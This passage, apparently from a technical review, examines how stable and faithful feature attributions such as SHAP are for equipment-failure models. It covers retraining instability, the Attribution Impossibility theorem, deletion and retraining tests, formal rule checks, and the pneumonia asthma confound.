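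Whether retraining or the choice of background sample causes more instability depends on the data. For a single neural network on the same breast cancer data, redrawing 50 background rows made 11% of pairs unstable, and using 200 rows reduced this to 4%. Retraining the network made 87% unstable. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that retraining generally mattered more than the background sample on datasets of 392 and 988 cases, but less on two datasets of about 45,000. A plant with millions of readings but only a few dozen failures may behave more like the small datasets.

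### The Attribution Impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* starts from three properties that someone might want in a ranking of inputs:

- Faithful: one input ranks above another whenever the model gives it the larger attribution.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training can produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

Here, "completeness" means only that the ranking covers every pair. Elsewhere it often means that the contributions add up to the prediction, which is the efficiency axiom.

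The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the Rashomon property holds. A complete ranking must put either bearing vibration or casing vibration first. Suppose it puts bearing vibration first. Because the ranking is stable, it must do the same for model B. But casing vibration has the larger attribution in model B, so a faithful ranking must put it first, which is a contradiction. Starting with casing vibration first leads to the same contradiction with model A.

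Caraker and colleagues define an input's attribution as its average absolute SHAP value over many cases. The same argument applies to a single alert if two possible models rank its inputs differently.

The conclusion depends mainly on the premise that the Rashomon property holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that the property is unavoidable when two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and the training algorithm favours neither column. Every model that relies more on one input then has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the other, and training is equally likely to produce either ranking of the two inputs. Two accelerometers on the same housing are nearly interchangeable, more so than a bearing sensor and a casing sensor.

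An engineer can't tell from correlation alone whether two inputs will swap ranks when the model is retrained. In the breast cancer data, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important.

### How unequal the attributions become

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how much a model favours one of two correlated inputs. For boosted trees, they assume that the first input chosen leaves only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other's variance to be useful, and that attributions are proportional to the number of times the trees split on each input. The ratio of the two attributions is then

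$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, so 100 splits would divide into 84 and 16. Real trees divide their splits more evenly. A single split captures at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed input, which lowers the predicted ratio to about 2.1 for trees with one split each. The measured ratio of split counts was 1.99 for these trees, 1.30 for trees of depth 3 and 2.49 for trees of depth 10. The researchers describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

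For the lasso, they give an infinite ratio, assuming it keeps one input from each correlated group and sets the others to zero. For random forests, they expect the ratio to approach 1 as the number of trees grows, because each tree trains independently and the choices average out. They didn't test either result on data. If the random-forest result holds, interchangeable inputs may still swap ranks after retraining, but their attributions will be nearly equal. Flip rates count such a swap the same as the change from (4, 0) to (0, 4).

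The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof, and this exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy those assumptions. For example, the lasso result does not apply when the true risk is $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and the training set is very large, because a lightly penalised lasso then gives the two vibrations almost equal weight instead of dropping one. The impossibility theorem is safer to rely on because it assumes only the Rashomon property, which a plant can test by retraining its model.

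### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at every pair of inputs with a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one such pair had its less common order in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20). By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

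The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of inputs, not the share of rankings that are wrong. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs that could be unstable. The share of datasets with an unstable pair was 35% among those with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among the rest.

The paper gives the survey's statistical power as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. In its table of detection rates for a single pair, the first figure applies when the pair's less common order has a true frequency of 10%, and the second when that frequency is 15%. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound, but false alarms can inflate that figure. A pair with a true frequency of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so ten such pairs, if independent, would make a dataset look unstable more often than not. The survey is good evidence that the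 problem is common in benchmark data, but the exact rate is uncertain, and industrial sensor data may differ.

### Whether conditional values help

Conditional values reduce the gap between the two features from 4 to 0.4, but the ranking still reverses between models. Bearing vibration leads by 2.2 to 1.8 under model A, and casing vibration leads by the same margin under model B.

Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility extends to conditional values when two inputs have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Their result concerns the order of the inputs, so a smaller gap between their values may still be useful. A reader who sees bars of 2.2 and 1.8 can recognise a near tie, which a ranking alone would not show.

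Their experiments don't establish how much conditional values help in practice, because they used the SHAP library's marginal mode. They acknowledge that this isn't a definitive test of conditional attribution. Their simulations also gave inconsistent results on how large the difference between two effects must be before their order becomes stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the reversal rate was 48% in one simulation and zero in another.

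### Testing pairs and averaging models

Caraker and colleagues recommend a sequence of checks. The engineer first finds groups of correlated inputs and screens them with a single model, by comparing how often its trees split on each input. If the screen flags a pair, the engineer trains five models and calculates

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt M}$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two inputs' attributions in one model, and $\bar D$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $D$ over $M$ models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the engineer reports a tie and averages the attributions over at least 25 models, a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP).

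A chart that passes the single-model screen may still be unstable. On the breast cancer data, the screen found only 27% of the unstable pairs, though 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable. With five models, the 5% threshold for $Z$ should be 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five values give only a rough estimate of $s$.

A bigger problem is that $Z$ tests whether the average difference between two bars is clearly positive or negative, not whether the next model will keep their order. Suppose 18 of 25 retrained models resemble model A and 7 resemble model B. The bearing bar minus the casing bar is 4 in the models like A and −4 in those like B, so $\bar D=1.76$, $s=3.67$ and $Z=2.4$. The pair passes the test, although 28% of the models reverse it. Caraker and colleagues state that passing means a flip rate of about 2.5% or less. But their own formula for the flip rate is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt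 M)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and it gives about 35% for a $Z$ of 1.96 from 25 models, so it is safer, and simpler, to count the reversals.

Averaging makes rankings more repeatable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate fell from 18.7% for single models to 3.7% for averages of 25 models. Resampling the explanation of a single model left the rate at 18.8%, so an interval calculated from one model can't replace retraining. In the companion paper's simulations, plain averaging over seeds worked as well as the full DASH procedure, which also varies the training settings and selects dissimilar models. On the breast cancer data, the rank correlation between runs was 0.925 with the full procedure and 0.862 with plain averaging.

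Keeping the chance of a wrongly ordered average below 5% takes about $2.71\,s^2/\bar D^2$ models, which can be more than 25. The hardest breast cancer pair would need about 120, and its order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25. The paper reports no flips with 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so they were probably comparing one average with itself.

An interval around the average can also mislead. If 25 models divide almost equally between A and B, the average bearing attribution is about 2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.8. Every model's attribution is either 0 or 4, both outside that interval. The chart should show the spread of the models' values instead.

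### Explaining the model that raised the alert

DASH's average over many models doesn't necessarily describe the one that raised the alert. If the plant runs model A, an averaged chart of (2, 2, 1) gives casing vibration 2 points, although model A doesn't use that reading. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend showing its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the model's own values are unstable.

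The plant could instead deploy the ensemble and trigger the alert from the average of the models' scores. The average of models A and B is $x_1+x_2+x_3$, and its marginal attributions for the alerted pump are (2, 2, 1). In the example where this formula is also the true risk, the squared error falls from 0.2 to zero. By the additivity axiom, the average of the models' attributions equals the attributions of their average score, provided that all the models use the same background data and the plant averages the scores on the same scale that the attributions use.

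The attributions must also keep their signs, whereas DASH rankings average absolute values. If an input contributes 1 in one model and −1 in another, its contribution to the averaged score is 0, but its average absolute contribution is 1.

Paillard and colleagues make a related proposal to explain a single large ensemble, but Caraker and colleagues object that this doesn't remove the instability. Part of their evidence is the boosted model with 15,000 trees. Boosting builds those trees in sequence, so the result doesn't count against an average of independently trained models. Such an average is harder to deploy in practice, because the plant has to validate, store and run every model and reset the alert threshold.

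### A retraining protocol

An engineer can run the following check before relying on a type of chart, and again whenever the training pipeline changes:

1. Choose the alerts to explain, including past alerts with known faults, and keep them out of all the training sets. Fix the value function and the background data. In the breast cancer tests, letting the explained cases vary along with the model raised the number of unstable pairs from 102 to 162.
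2. Explain the deployed model several times with new sampling seeds, then with new background samples from the same population. Increase both sample sizes until the remaining variation is too small to change which part a mechanic would inspect.
3. Train about five models with only the seed changed and five with only the training data changed, to see which matters more. Then train 25 with both changed, leaving out a different fifth of the machines each time. Leaving out random rows is too mild a test, because neighbouring readings from one machine are nearly identical.
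4. Discard models whose validation error is clearly worse than the deployed model's. Check whether the rest still raise each alert. If many don't, the prediction itself is unstable, and the explanation is a secondary problem.
5. For each alert, count how often the order reverses between inputs that point to different parts. Do the same for group attributions.
6. Show the deployed model's chart with the range of each bar across the retrained models and the number of models that agree on the order.

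A reasonable rule is to report a tie if 3 or more of the 25 models reverse the order. If none do, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. The engineer can stop early if the first few models already disagree.

For the alerted pump, bearing vibration might rank above casing vibration in 14 of 25 models, while the vibration group gets 4 points in all of them. These results would support investigating vibration before load, but not ranking one vibration sensor above the other. Training more models is unlikely to help. If the two inputs are interchangeable, the tie will remain, and even if one sensor ranked first slightly more often across a thousand models, that wouldn't show which part had failed.

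When the tied inputs measure the same part, the mechanic can inspect that part. When they point to different parts, the mechanic could check whether the casing mounts are tight and compare the vibration frequencies with those expected from a damaged bearing. If no such test is available, it makes sense to start with the quicker, more easily reversed inspection, which here means checking the mounts before opening the bearing housing. A loose bolt doesn't rule out a worn bearing, so the mechanic should tighten the bolt and measure the vibration again before returning the pump to service.

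## Testing an attribution against the model

A chart that stays the same after retraining can still misdescribe the model. Suppose the software plotted how far each reading was from average. For the alerted pump, whose readings for bearing vibration, casing vibration and load are 2, 2 and 1, the chart would show (2, 2, 1) after every retraining because it ignores the model. An attribution also needs faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model does when its inputs change. An engineer can test this without touching the pump by altering the inputs or the model and checking how the score or the chart changes.

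### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes inputs in the order the chart gives:

1. Rank the inputs by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign.
2. Replace the top input with a reference value, such as the fleet average, and run the model again.
3. Replace the next input as well, and continue until none is left, recording the score each time.
4. Repeat the test with the inputs in random orders.

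Model A, $2x_1+x_3$, scores the alerted pump at 5 and has marginal attributions of (4, 0, 1). Replacing bearing vibration with its average, 0, lowers the score to 1, and replacing load as well lowers it to 0. Replacing inputs in random order would give an average score of 3.3 after one replacement and 1.7 after two. The chart passes because its order lowers the score faster than random order does. The test needs this comparison because replacing almost any inputs changes the score, so a fall of 4 points means little on its own.

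An insertion test starts with every input at its reference value and then restores the actual values, beginning with the top-ranked inputs. Model A's score rises from 0 to 4 and then to 5. Passing this test shows that the top-ranked inputs are enough to reproduce most of the prediction, while passing a deletion test shows that the prediction changes without them.

The two tests can disagree when sensors are redundant. If a model scores the pump by the larger of its two vibration readings, deleting either one changes nothing, as with occlusion, but revealing either one restores the full score. A deletion curve may therefore start flat because one sensor duplicates another, even if the attribution chart is right.

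Ranking by size also mixes inputs that raised the score with inputs that lowered it. For the pump, the attributions under the model $3x_1-x_2+x_3$ are (6, −2, 1). Deleting bearing vibration lowers the score from 5 to −1, a change of 6, but deleting casing vibration as well raises it to 1, a total change of 4. Testing positive and negative attributions separately avoids this cancellation.

### How correlation spoils deletion

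After the first deletion, model A receives a bearing vibration reading of 0 and a casing vibration reading of 2. A bearing reading of 0 implies a casing reading near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a casing reading of 2 is 4.6 standard deviations away. Model A is linear and treats this off-manifold input like any other, but a flexible model may not.

Model C gives the same score as model A, but adds 10 points whenever bearing vibration exceeds casing vibration by more than 1.5. Deleting bearing vibration lowers its score from 5 to 1, while deleting casing vibration raises it from 5 to 15. Judging charts by how much the first deletion changes the score would therefore favor a chart with casing vibration at the top, even though that reading hardly ever affects a real pump's score.

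One remedy, conditional fill-in, replaces a deleted reading with values that are likely given the remaining readings, as Prediction Difference Analysis does. Deleting bearing vibration then lowers model A's score only to 4.6. This method avoids combinations of readings that no pump could produce, but it changes which chart does best. The second reading to be deleted is load under the marginal chart and casing vibration under the conditional chart, whose attributions are (2.2, 1.8, 1).

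| Order of deletion (model A) | Scores with average fill-in | Scores with conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal chart: bearing, load, casing | 1, 0, 0 | 4.6, 3.6, 0 |
| Conditional chart: bearing, casing, load | 1, 1, 0 | 4.6, 1, 0 |

The marginal chart does better in a deletion test when deleted inputs are replaced with averages, and the conditional chart does better when they are replaced with values conditional on the remaining inputs. A deletion test therefore can't determine which value function to use. It can measure how well the software estimated the chosen one, as long as the replacement values follow that function's rule.

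Deleting related inputs as a group is simpler. Replacing both vibration readings lowers the output of models A, B and C from 5 to 1, and a pump with average vibration and slightly high load is ordinary. But this test can't check how the chart divides credit between the two sensors. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes neural networks that explain themselves by groups of inputs, argues that this loss is unavoidable. It presents very simple functions, with only one group of correlated inputs, for which no set of single-input attributions is accurate. It also presents a positive result for grouped attributions.

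### Removing inputs and retraining

The remaining remedy is to let a new model learn from data with the inputs already missing. The remove-and-retrain test, often called ROAR, works as follows:

1. Calculate attributions for every case in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each case's inputs, say 20%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training data and measure its error on the altered test data.
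4. Do the same after removing a random 20%, and compare the errors.

The new model was trained on many cases with missing inputs, so unfamiliar combinations of inputs no longer explain a rise in error. If removing the highlighted inputs raises error more than removing random ones, the highlighted inputs carry information about the outcome that the remaining inputs can't replace.

That is a claim about the data, and a chart can fail this test even if it describes the model correctly. As with LOCO, a retrained pump model can use casing vibration in place of bearing vibration, so a chart with load at the top would score better. Removing both vibration readings avoids this problem.

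Removing different inputs from different cases can also reveal the outcome to the retrained model. Suppose the attribution method picks bearing vibration for failing pumps and load for healthy ones. The retrained model can then predict failure from which reading is missing, and the error may hardly rise. Using one removal order for the whole fleet avoids this, but it no longer tests individual charts. The test also requires training many models. Five removal levels with five seeds each, for both the chart's order and a random one, require 50.

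### Randomising the model

A model-randomisation check tests whether attributions depend on the model. The engineer computes attributions for a few alerts, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and computes attributions for the same alerts again. Some versions replace all the weights at once, and others replace one layer at a time, starting at the output. If the attributions barely change, they can't reflect what the model learned. Tree models don't have weights like these, but the engineer can train a second model on shuffled labels and compare the two models' attributions.

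The chart of distances from average would fail this check, because it would show (2, 2, 1) for any weights. Passing is only weak evidence that a chart is correct, because one with the bearing and casing labels swapped would still change when the weights changed. An extreme reading can also make a sound method appear to fail. If one sensor is eight standard deviations from average and the others are close to normal, methods that multiply each sensor's weight by its distance from average will rank that sensor first under most random weights. The engineer should therefore use several alerts with different extreme readings.

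### Deletion tests on simulated turbofan engines

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to networks trained on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated turbofan data. The networks predict remaining useful life (RUL) in flight cycles, capped at 125, from the last 30 cycles of sensor readings. An attribution here covers a grid with one cell for each sensor in each cycle.

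One study used Integrated Gradients and occlusion to explain an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, and attention weights to explain a Transformer. On 40 test engines, the researchers zeroed the top 20% of cells and measured how far the prediction moved. They also started from an all-zero grid and inserted the top 20%. To test stability, they added random noise of 0.05 standard deviations to the inputs. They trained a second LSTM to measure seed agreement.

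| Method and network | Change after deletion (cycles) | Remaining gap after insertion (cycles) | Agreement under noise | Seed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion, LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention, Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.98 | Not measured |

The noise test didn't separate the methods. A chart that barely changes under sensor noise can still highlight cells that hardly affect the prediction, or change considerably when someone retrains the network. The seed agreement figures compare only two LSTMs, so they don't show how much agreement varies between pairs.

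The deletion results are harder to interpret. Attention's result of 13 cycles came from a different network, which might be less sensitive to any deletion. Running Integrated Gradients on the Transformer would have separated the effect of the method from that of the network. Nguyen and colleagues also gave every sensor in a cycle the same attention weight, so deleting the top 20% of cells removed about six whole cycles, whereas the other methods could pick particular sensors. The study reports no random deletions, so it's unclear whether 13 cycles is better than chance.

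Correlation between sensors affects all three figures. Because the researchers standardised the readings, a zeroed cell holds the training average. Many sensors drift together as a simulated engine wears, so zeroing some of them makes the engine look worn on one sensor and average on another. Part of the 36-cycle change may be the LSTM's response to that mixture.

The researchers repeated the deletion test on two harder sets of engines that fly under six operating conditions, using one LSTM and 20 engines per set. Occlusion moved the predictions by 61 and 52 cycles, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it also ranks cells by zeroing them. An average across six operating conditions may also match none of them, which would make the zeroed cells even less realistic.

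The study is reasonable evidence that Integrated Gradients and occlusion find cells that these LSTMs respond to, but it doesn't show how much better they are than attention. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against using attention weights to identify a faulty sensor, which their maps couldn't do in any case.

### What an attribution reveals about the model's response

Engineers often want to know how the score would respond if a reading rose or fell a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can't reliably answer this. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and marginal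 Shapley values have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are linear in this sense only if the inputs are independent.

A small change to model A shows why the theorem holds. The new model replaces the term $2x_1$ with a curve that rises by 3 points per unit until $x_1=1.6$ and then falls by 2 points per unit. The curve peaks at 4.8 and is back down to 4 at $x_1=2$, so the pump still scores 5. With an average pump as the reference, any complete and linear method gives both models attributions of (4, 0, 1). Yet slightly more bearing vibration raises model A's score and lowers the new model's score. The attribution depends on the curve's values at 0 and 2, not on its slope at 2.

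The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two possible responses, such as a rising and a falling score. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each response when it is present, taken over the worst model that shows it. For any decision rule based on the attribution,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The result requires that the background data include values outside the range in question, and that training could produce any model with the given response near the case and two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. Tree models don't meet it exactly because their output changes in steps, but a stepped version of the curve would cause the same problem.

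The theorem applies even to simple models, since its formal condition requires very little complexity and the new pump model has only one bend. This weakens the claim in *Sum-of-Parts* that the theorem is unsurprising because a linear summary naturally fails on a highly complex model. A better objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and an engineer who knows that a model is nearly linear can infer much more.

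Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average case. They take models of the form $ax^n-x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution and explain the prediction at $x=1$. Under a condition on the background data, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of models. For example, suppose $n=2$ and the background data have mean 0 and variance 0.75. The slope is then $2a-1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. The attribution is $0.25a-1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4. In about 31% of models, $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, so the slope is positive but the attribution is negative.

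One set of experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks trained per dataset, and varied one input at a time around 20 test cases. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower an input and whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

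The raise-or-lower result partly reflects the researchers' rule for reading attributions, which took a positive attribution to mean that raising the input raises the output. For a pump with a bearing vibration of −2, model A's attribution is −4, yet raising the reading raises the score. The rule would fail about half the time on a linear model whose readings are equally likely to be above or below average. It works better when the baseline is each input's minimum, because no reading can then be below the baseline. Integrated Gradients generally performed better with that baseline. The experiment is still a fair warning, since Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published applications.

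They recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a reading matters within some range, the engineer samples values from that range, runs the model on each and checks whether the score moves. If the score can't change faster than $L$ points per unit, a movement of $\varepsilon$ points must be visible over a stretch of about $2\varepsilon/L$. With $n$ random queries over a range of width $\delta$, the chance of detecting it is

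$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the limit is 10 points per unit, the range is one unit and the movement is half a point, each query has a 10% chance of success, and 22 queries give a 90% chance of at least one success. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 queries.

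Direct queries do better than attributions here because they measure the model's response to changes near the case's actual inputs. They also let the engineer choose a plausible change. Lowering the alerted pump's bearing and casing vibration together from 2 to 1 takes model A's score from 5 to 3, without pairing high bearing vibration with low casing vibration.

### Inputs that cannot change the prediction

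Logical analysis tests an attribution more strictly than sampling because it can cover every combination of input values. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee a prediction whatever the other inputs are, where dropping any input from the set would break the guarantee. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and show that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above relevant ones.

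Their example is a decision tree with four yes/no inputs. For a physical version, suppose an alarm sounds if a pump is not in maintenance mode and exactly one of three probes has tripped. In the case being explained, the pump is in normal mode, no probe has tripped and the alarm is silent. With these probe readings, the alarm would be silent in either mode, so the mode is irrelevant. Yet the mode's Shapley value is 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each probe.

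The mode gets a large value because the alarm can sound only in normal mode, so learning that the pump is in that mode doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value correctly measures this shift in expectation. Correlation isn't the cause, since Marques-Silva and Huang treat all 16 combinations as equally likely, which makes the inputs independent. But the value doesn't tell a technician what is keeping the alarm silent. Four direct queries to the model would show that switching the mode changes nothing and that tripping any one probe sets off the alarm.

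A test of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs found that Shapley values ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in at least one case for 62% of the functions, and ranked an irrelevant input first in at least one case for 1.9%. Each function has 16 cases, and the rates across all cases are about 10% and 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of yes/no inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

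*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) lists two possible criticisms, that small logical functions are weak evidence about trained models and that Shapley values have other definitions. The first applies to some extent to the percentages, because most of the 65,534 functions follow no pattern that a machine would produce. It applies less to the example, since an alarm with a maintenance mode is ordinary logic.

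The second reply suggests a repair that the critics have largely adopted. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects existing SHAP scores where rigour matters but keeps the Shapley value and proposes a new way to compute it that avoids the reported flaws. The new scores use a different value function. For example, $v(S)$ could be 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the alarm example, only sets containing all three probes have a value of 1, so each probe gets 1/3 and the mode gets 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) notes other proposed replacements, including indices of voting power.

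*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still describes Shapley values as a prime example of provable lack of rigour. That criticism assumes that importance means logical relevance, which has its own weakness when inputs are correlated. A logical guarantee must hold for every combination of inputs, so an input can count as relevant solely because it changes the model's output for off-manifold combinations, which the equipment is unlikely to produce.

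### Checking a model against physical rules

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still make a bad prediction look reasonable. Kumar (2026) gives an example from earthquake engineering in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. Lateral spreading happens when shaking liquefies soil and the ground slides towards a riverbank or other open face. Kumar trained an XGBoost model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using groundwater depth, distance to the open face, slope and strength of shaking as inputs. The model classified 82.5% of test sites correctly.

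He then wrote down four rules that the model should obey:

- It should not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m.
- Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- It should not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from an open face in shaking below 0.35 g.
- The same limit should hold on almost flat ground, a weaker version of the third rule.

To check a rule, Kumar converts the trees into nested if-then-else formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks it. In his two-tree illustration, the first tree can add −0.1 or 0.05 when groundwater is deeper than 5 m, and the second can add 0.2 or −0.3. A positive total means spreading. The solver returns a site that produces 0.05 and 0.2, which breaks the rule because the total is 0.25. If no combination gave a positive total, the solver would have proved that the rule holds for every input in the allowed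 range.

The full model broke all four rules. At one site that violated the groundwater rule, the water was 5.65 m deep and the model gave a 91% probability of spreading. These were the SHAP values, in log-odds:

| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Distance to open face | +1.67 |
| Strength of shaking | +0.61 |
| Slope | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | −0.12 |

An engineer reading this chart would see a plausible account of a dangerous site, with groundwater last. The SHAP value for groundwater is accurate, because the model did give depth little influence here. But deep groundwater should have overridden everything else, and the chart doesn't show that this influence is missing. With the other contributions unchanged, groundwater would have needed a value of about −2.4 to bring the prediction down to the threshold.

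The solver also found breaches that testing missed. For the distance rule, Kumar tried up to 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs without finding a breach, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. A tree model's score can jump between neighbouring input values, so no number of queries guarantees detection. This breach may matter little in practice because it lies just past the limit, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the open face, and has a predicted probability of 54%. The groundwater breach is more worrying, and the model also broke that rule at every other threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m.

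A breach shows that the model breaks a rule for at least one input, not that it misjudges every site with deep groundwater. The solver searches combinations of values that may never occur together, so an engineer has to judge whether a counterexample could be a real site. The rules are specific to Christchurch, and satisfying them doesn't make a model accurate.

To repair the model, Kumar retrained XGBoost so that risk could only rise with shaking and only fall with groundwater depth and distance. Accuracy dropped to 69.3% (always predicting "no spreading" would score about 58%), and the model still broke every rule except the one about shaking. A different additive model with constraints on all four inputs satisfied three rules at 67.2% accuracy and narrowly broke the groundwater rule, with a probability of 50.3%.

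Pump models can have the same kind of fault. The model $3x_1-x_2+x_3$ breaks the rule that more casing vibration ($x_2$) should never lower the risk. For a pump with average casing vibration, the attribution for that input is zero, so the pump's chart doesn't show the fault.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Question | Suitable test | Precaution with correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attribution depend on the trained model at all? | Model randomisation | Use alerts with different extreme readings |
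| Did the highlighted inputs move this score? | Deletion and insertion, compared with random orders | Match the fill-in to the value function, or delete groups |
| How would the score respond to a small change? | Direct queries | Change related readings together |
| Do these inputs carry information about failure that the others lack? | Remove and retrain | Remove groups, in one order for the whole fleet |
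| Which inputs guarantee this prediction? | Logical relevance | Check whether the deciding combinations can occur |
| Does the model ever break a known rule? | Formal verification | Check whether the counterexample could be real |

Randomisation and deletion tests take little enough effort to run whenever a plant adopts a new attribution method or model. Rule checks are worth the effort when a wrong prediction could cause serious harm and engineers can state in advance what the model must never do. All six tests examine only software and data, so trials on equipment are needed to find out whether a repair will work.

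## When an attribution can guide a repair or a change of settings

An attribution can pass every test of how well it describes the model and still suggest the wrong repair. Suppose a worn bearing vibrates and shakes the casing. Model B, $2x_2+x_3$, uses only casing vibration ($x_2$) and load ($x_3$). The alerted pump has readings of (2, 2, 1) for bearing vibration, casing vibration and load, and its marginal attributions are (0, 4, 1). A technician who follows these attributions attaches a damping pad to the casing. The casing reading falls from 2 to 0.5, the score falls from 5 to 2 and the alert clears, but the bearing is still worn.

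The pad also makes the next alert less likely. If further wear raised the bearing vibration to 3, an undamped casing would read about 2.7, and model B would score the pump at 6.4. With the pad, the casing would read about 1.2 and the score would be 3.4, so a plant with an alert threshold of 4 would get no warning.

### The pneumonia model

A medical project in the 1990s had the same problem. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned a set of rules from patient records, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less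 often than other patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble early and seek care sooner.

A chart that gave asthma a negative contribution to predicted risk would describe both the model and the records correctly. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept such patients alive. The model predicts risk under the usual treatment, while the admission decision depends on the risk without it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore considers such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

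Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients. It learned the same asthma effect, which an expert could delete or redraw because the model has a separate term for each input. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. If someone removed only the asthma input and retrained, these related inputs could absorb part of its effect. The correct size of the asthma term is also hard to estimate from the records, because most patients with asthma received intensive care.

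The attribution is still useful here because a doctor who sees that asthma lowered the score can object. The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, but the team rejected them because it couldn't see what other dangerous patterns they had learned.

Maintenance records can produce the same pattern. If a plant inspects its oldest pumps every week, those pumps may fail less often than newer ones, and a model will learn to predict lower risk for older pumps. A manager who cut the weekly inspections for this reason would bring the failures back.

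### Causal Shapley values

One response is to add knowledge of the equipment to the attribution. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use this value function:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression to defend marginal values, but they took $do$ to mean overwriting some numbers in the model's input row and leaving the rest unchanged. Heskes and colleagues take it to mean setting the physical quantities themselves. The other quantities then respond according to a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) that the user must supply.

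In the pump's graph, an arrow runs from bearing vibration to casing vibration. Setting bearing vibration to 2 raises the expected casing vibration to 1.8, but setting casing vibration to 2 leaves the expected bearing vibration at 0. For model B, the two orders give:

| Order of setting (model B) | Added by bearing vibration | Added by casing vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing, then casing | 3.6 − 0 = 3.6 | 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 |
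| Casing, then bearing | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | 1.8 | 2.2 |

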